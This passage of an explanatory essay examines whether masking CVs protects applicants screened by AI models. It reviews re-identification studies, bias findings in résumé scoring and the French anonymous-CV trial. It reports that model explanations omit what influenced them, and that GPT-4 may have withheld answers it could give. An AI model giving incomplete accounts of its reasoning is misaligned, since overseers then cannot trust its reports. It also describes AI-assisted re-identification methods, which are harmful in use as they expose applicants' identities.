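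An employer could measure this risk by counting how many people a file could plausibly describe. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*. An auditor runs an identification program on files whose subjects are known. For each file, the program ranks candidates and gives each a probability, and the auditor scores the file by adding up the probabilities from the top of the list down to the right person. With 99 such files and a target of 90%, the auditor takes the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new file, the candidates whose scores fall within the cutoff form a shortlist that has at least a 90% probability of including the right person.

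If the shortlist for Pellinger's CV contained three people, the employer would know to remove more detail. The guarantee holds only if her file resembles the test files, she is among the candidates the program considers, and nobody uses a stronger program. If the model gained a new search tool, the guarantee would have to be recalculated.

### How often models identify people

Researchers have directly tested whether models can identify people from several kinds of text. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,000 anonymized profiles of startup founders to test whether models can predict which founders will succeed. A model that recognized a founder might recall the outcome instead of predicting it, so the researchers measured recognition too. Lermen and colleagues tested models on profiles of users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and on Anthropic's interviews with scientists.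 *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), the oldest of these studies, used anonymized rulings of Switzerland's highest court.

| Text | Outside sources | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' education and job records before anonymization | Web search | 77.0% |
| The same records | None | 17.2% |
| Founders' profiles after anonymization | Web search | 15.1% |
| The same profiles | None | 1.3% |
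| Hacker News profiles without direct identifiers | Web search | 67% (226 of 338) |
| Interviews with scientists about their research | Web search | 27% (9 of 33) |
| Swiss court rulings from 2019 | None | 1 of 7,673 |
| Swiss rulings that the researchers had linked to news stories | News articles supplied | 5 of 7 |

Access to outside sources made the largest difference. The comparison for founders is not exact, because Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search and DeepSeek-R1 relied on memory, but the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap. An employer that masks CVs should therefore also switch off the model's web search.

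The founders' profiles are the closest of these texts to a CV. Chen and colleagues removed names, companies, places and dates, grouped job lengths into ranges, and merged industries into 61 categories. They replaced each university's name with its position in an international ranking. The tests used 300 successful founders, who are the hardest to anonymize. Smaller tests suggested that unsuccessful founders were about a third as likely to be recognized. The researchers also dropped founders whom models had identified at least twice, which an employer cannot do with applicants whose careers are too distinctive.

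The Hacker News figure probably overstates the danger to most people, because the users in the test were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues needed to know who each user was, so they chose people who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. The program gave a wrong name 25 times, so about 90% of the names it offered were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process. The result for the scientists is less certain because the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each match was correct.

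Lermen and colleagues also tested how the number of candidates affects success, this time by matching known LinkedIn profiles to anonymized Hacker News accounts. When tuned so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, their system found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Adding candidates thus reduced success less than one might expect. The amount of text mattered more. When they split film fans' Reddit posts into two sets, they matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who mentioned at least ten. A long CV should similarly be easier to identify than a short one.

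The single success among 7,673 Swiss rulings came from small models trained on legal text and is mainly of historical interest. Nyffenegger and colleagues tried GPT-4, then the strongest model available to them, on only 50 rulings, and each time it answered that the text did not mention the person. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy, so its answers may reflect that training as much as a lack of knowledge. When they masked the names in Wikipedia biographies instead, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for 71% of them within five guesses.

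When given relevant news articles, the same model identified the person in five of the seven linked rulings, although it gave the full name in only one. The researchers had needed to combine several articles to identify each person, because each article mentioned different facts. A model that can't identify the person in an anonymized ruling from memory may still be able to do so with access to news articles.

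### Recoverable information and the decision

A defender of masking can reply that what a model could infer matters only if the model acts on it. A recruiter who hears an applicant's voice on the phone usually knows her sex and may still treat her fairly. The rates above don't show that anyone was scored differently.

Chen and Xiao's results support this reply. When the nine models scored the same résumés from 0 to 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points. The Chilean study of elite surnames also found a strong association but almost no effect on scores. Chen and Xiao's shortlisting test is less informative because most of the models advanced every applicant, which left no room for discrimination.

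*Small Changes, Big Impact* reports contrary evidence. The researchers had models either compare two résumés or score them separately, then counted how often each group won or reached the top score for a job. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups, but it would not explain why the models broadly agreed on the order. Chinese men most often came first, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to come last.

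These two findings are more compatible than they look. Suppose a model gives two groups the same top score in 93 of 100 jobs, and gives one group one point less in the other seven. Their average scores differ by only 0.07 points, well within Chen and Xiao's limit. Yet the lower-scoring group misses the top score in seven more jobs, which is a serious loss if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Chen and Xiao also measured how often each group reached the top score, but their estimates were imprecise and the groups' ranking varied between models.

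Chen and Xiao found a much larger gap when they made models choose between a minority applicant and an Anglo one without allowing a tie. The ratio of the two selection rates was 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination in an audit. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of comparisons equal, and the gap disappeared. They attribute the gap to the test, since the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first and preferred résumés with an extra section to those without one. As in Rozado's comparisons, a slight preference could still matter to an employer that has to choose.

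A gap in outcomes does not prove that the model inferred anyone's ethnicity. "Robotics Club" may suggest a man, but it may also suggest technical skill. The Singapore researchers tried to rule out this explanation by using résumés that differed only in the languages listed. None of the jobs required a particular language, yet the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested. Even so, a model might reasonably expect Mandarin to be useful in a mostly Chinese city. Karvonen and Marks found that a college's alumni network could shift interview rates in the same way as a name. An applicant can lose an interview because of such a proxy whether or not the model infers the applicant's group.

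There is less evidence on whether models use an identity they can work out. Chen and colleagues investigated this after models predicted founders' success unusually well in one batch of 1,500 anonymized profiles. In a sample of 300 founders from that batch, models could identify 4.3% without search and 7.3% with it, and no prediction mentioned who a founder was. The batch had more founders with spectacular earlier successes, which explains the accuracy better. Across the whole collection, 29.1% of the founders GPT-4o picked succeeded, compared with 9% of all founders, so the anonymized profiles still contained a good deal of useful information.

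This is reassuring about the average, but it doesn't show what happens to the few people a model does recognize. Models' explanations often omit what influenced them, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did with race, so an explanation that doesn't mention a founder's identity is weak evidence that the identity had no influence. None of the re-identification studies compared the scores of people a model could identify with those of people it could not. Researchers could test this with masked CVs from volunteers. They would replace one identifying detail with an equally impressive but common one, then check whether the score changed only in models that had recognized the person.

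### When hiding names hurts applicants

Hiding names can also harm the people it is meant to protect, even when it works as intended. The best evidence comes from human recruiters in France. In 2009 and 2010, the French public employment service offered to anonymize résumés for employers with more than 50 staff. According to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials of social policies, 1,005 employers agreed to take part, 62% of those invited. For each vacancy, the employer was randomly assigned to receive either ordinary résumés or ones without the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

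The researchers followed 1,268 applicants. They classed applicants as minority candidates if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighborhood. Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points less likely when they were anonymous. The gap in job offers also widened, by 3.7 points. Employers held as many interviews as before, so the change affected who got them. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that minority candidates' chances of an interview fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6.

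*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) gives two explanations. The first is that employers could choose whether to take part, and those who did were already more likely than the others to interview minority candidates. Anonymity stopped them from doing so. Employers who discriminated against minorities had more reason to stay out, and the trial could not show how anonymity would have affected the decisions of those who did.

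The second explanation concerns how employers interpret weaknesses in a résumé. Minority candidates more often had gaps in their employment, but the participating employers penalized them less for those gaps than they penalized other candidates. The employers may have reasoned that someone from a poor neighborhood, or with a foreign name, had faced a harder job market. An anonymous résumé still showed the gap but hid the name and neighborhood that might have led an employer to excuse it.

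Anonymity did have some of its intended effects. According to The Connexion, it weakened the tendency of men to recruit men, women to recruit women and young people to recruit the young. The government nevertheless abandoned the policy in 2015. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* cautions that a compulsory scheme, which would also cover employers who declined to take part, might have had quite different results.

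Both explanations could apply to language models. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black applicants, and masking names would remove that advantage along with any disadvantage in other models. Whether this makes the results fairer depends on whether the advantage was fair. Masking can also remove the explanation for a weakness. If the software removed the line in Pellinger's CV explaining that her employer had closed, her CV would still show that she had not worked since 2024, but not why. A fixed rule for scoring career breaks could reduce this risk.
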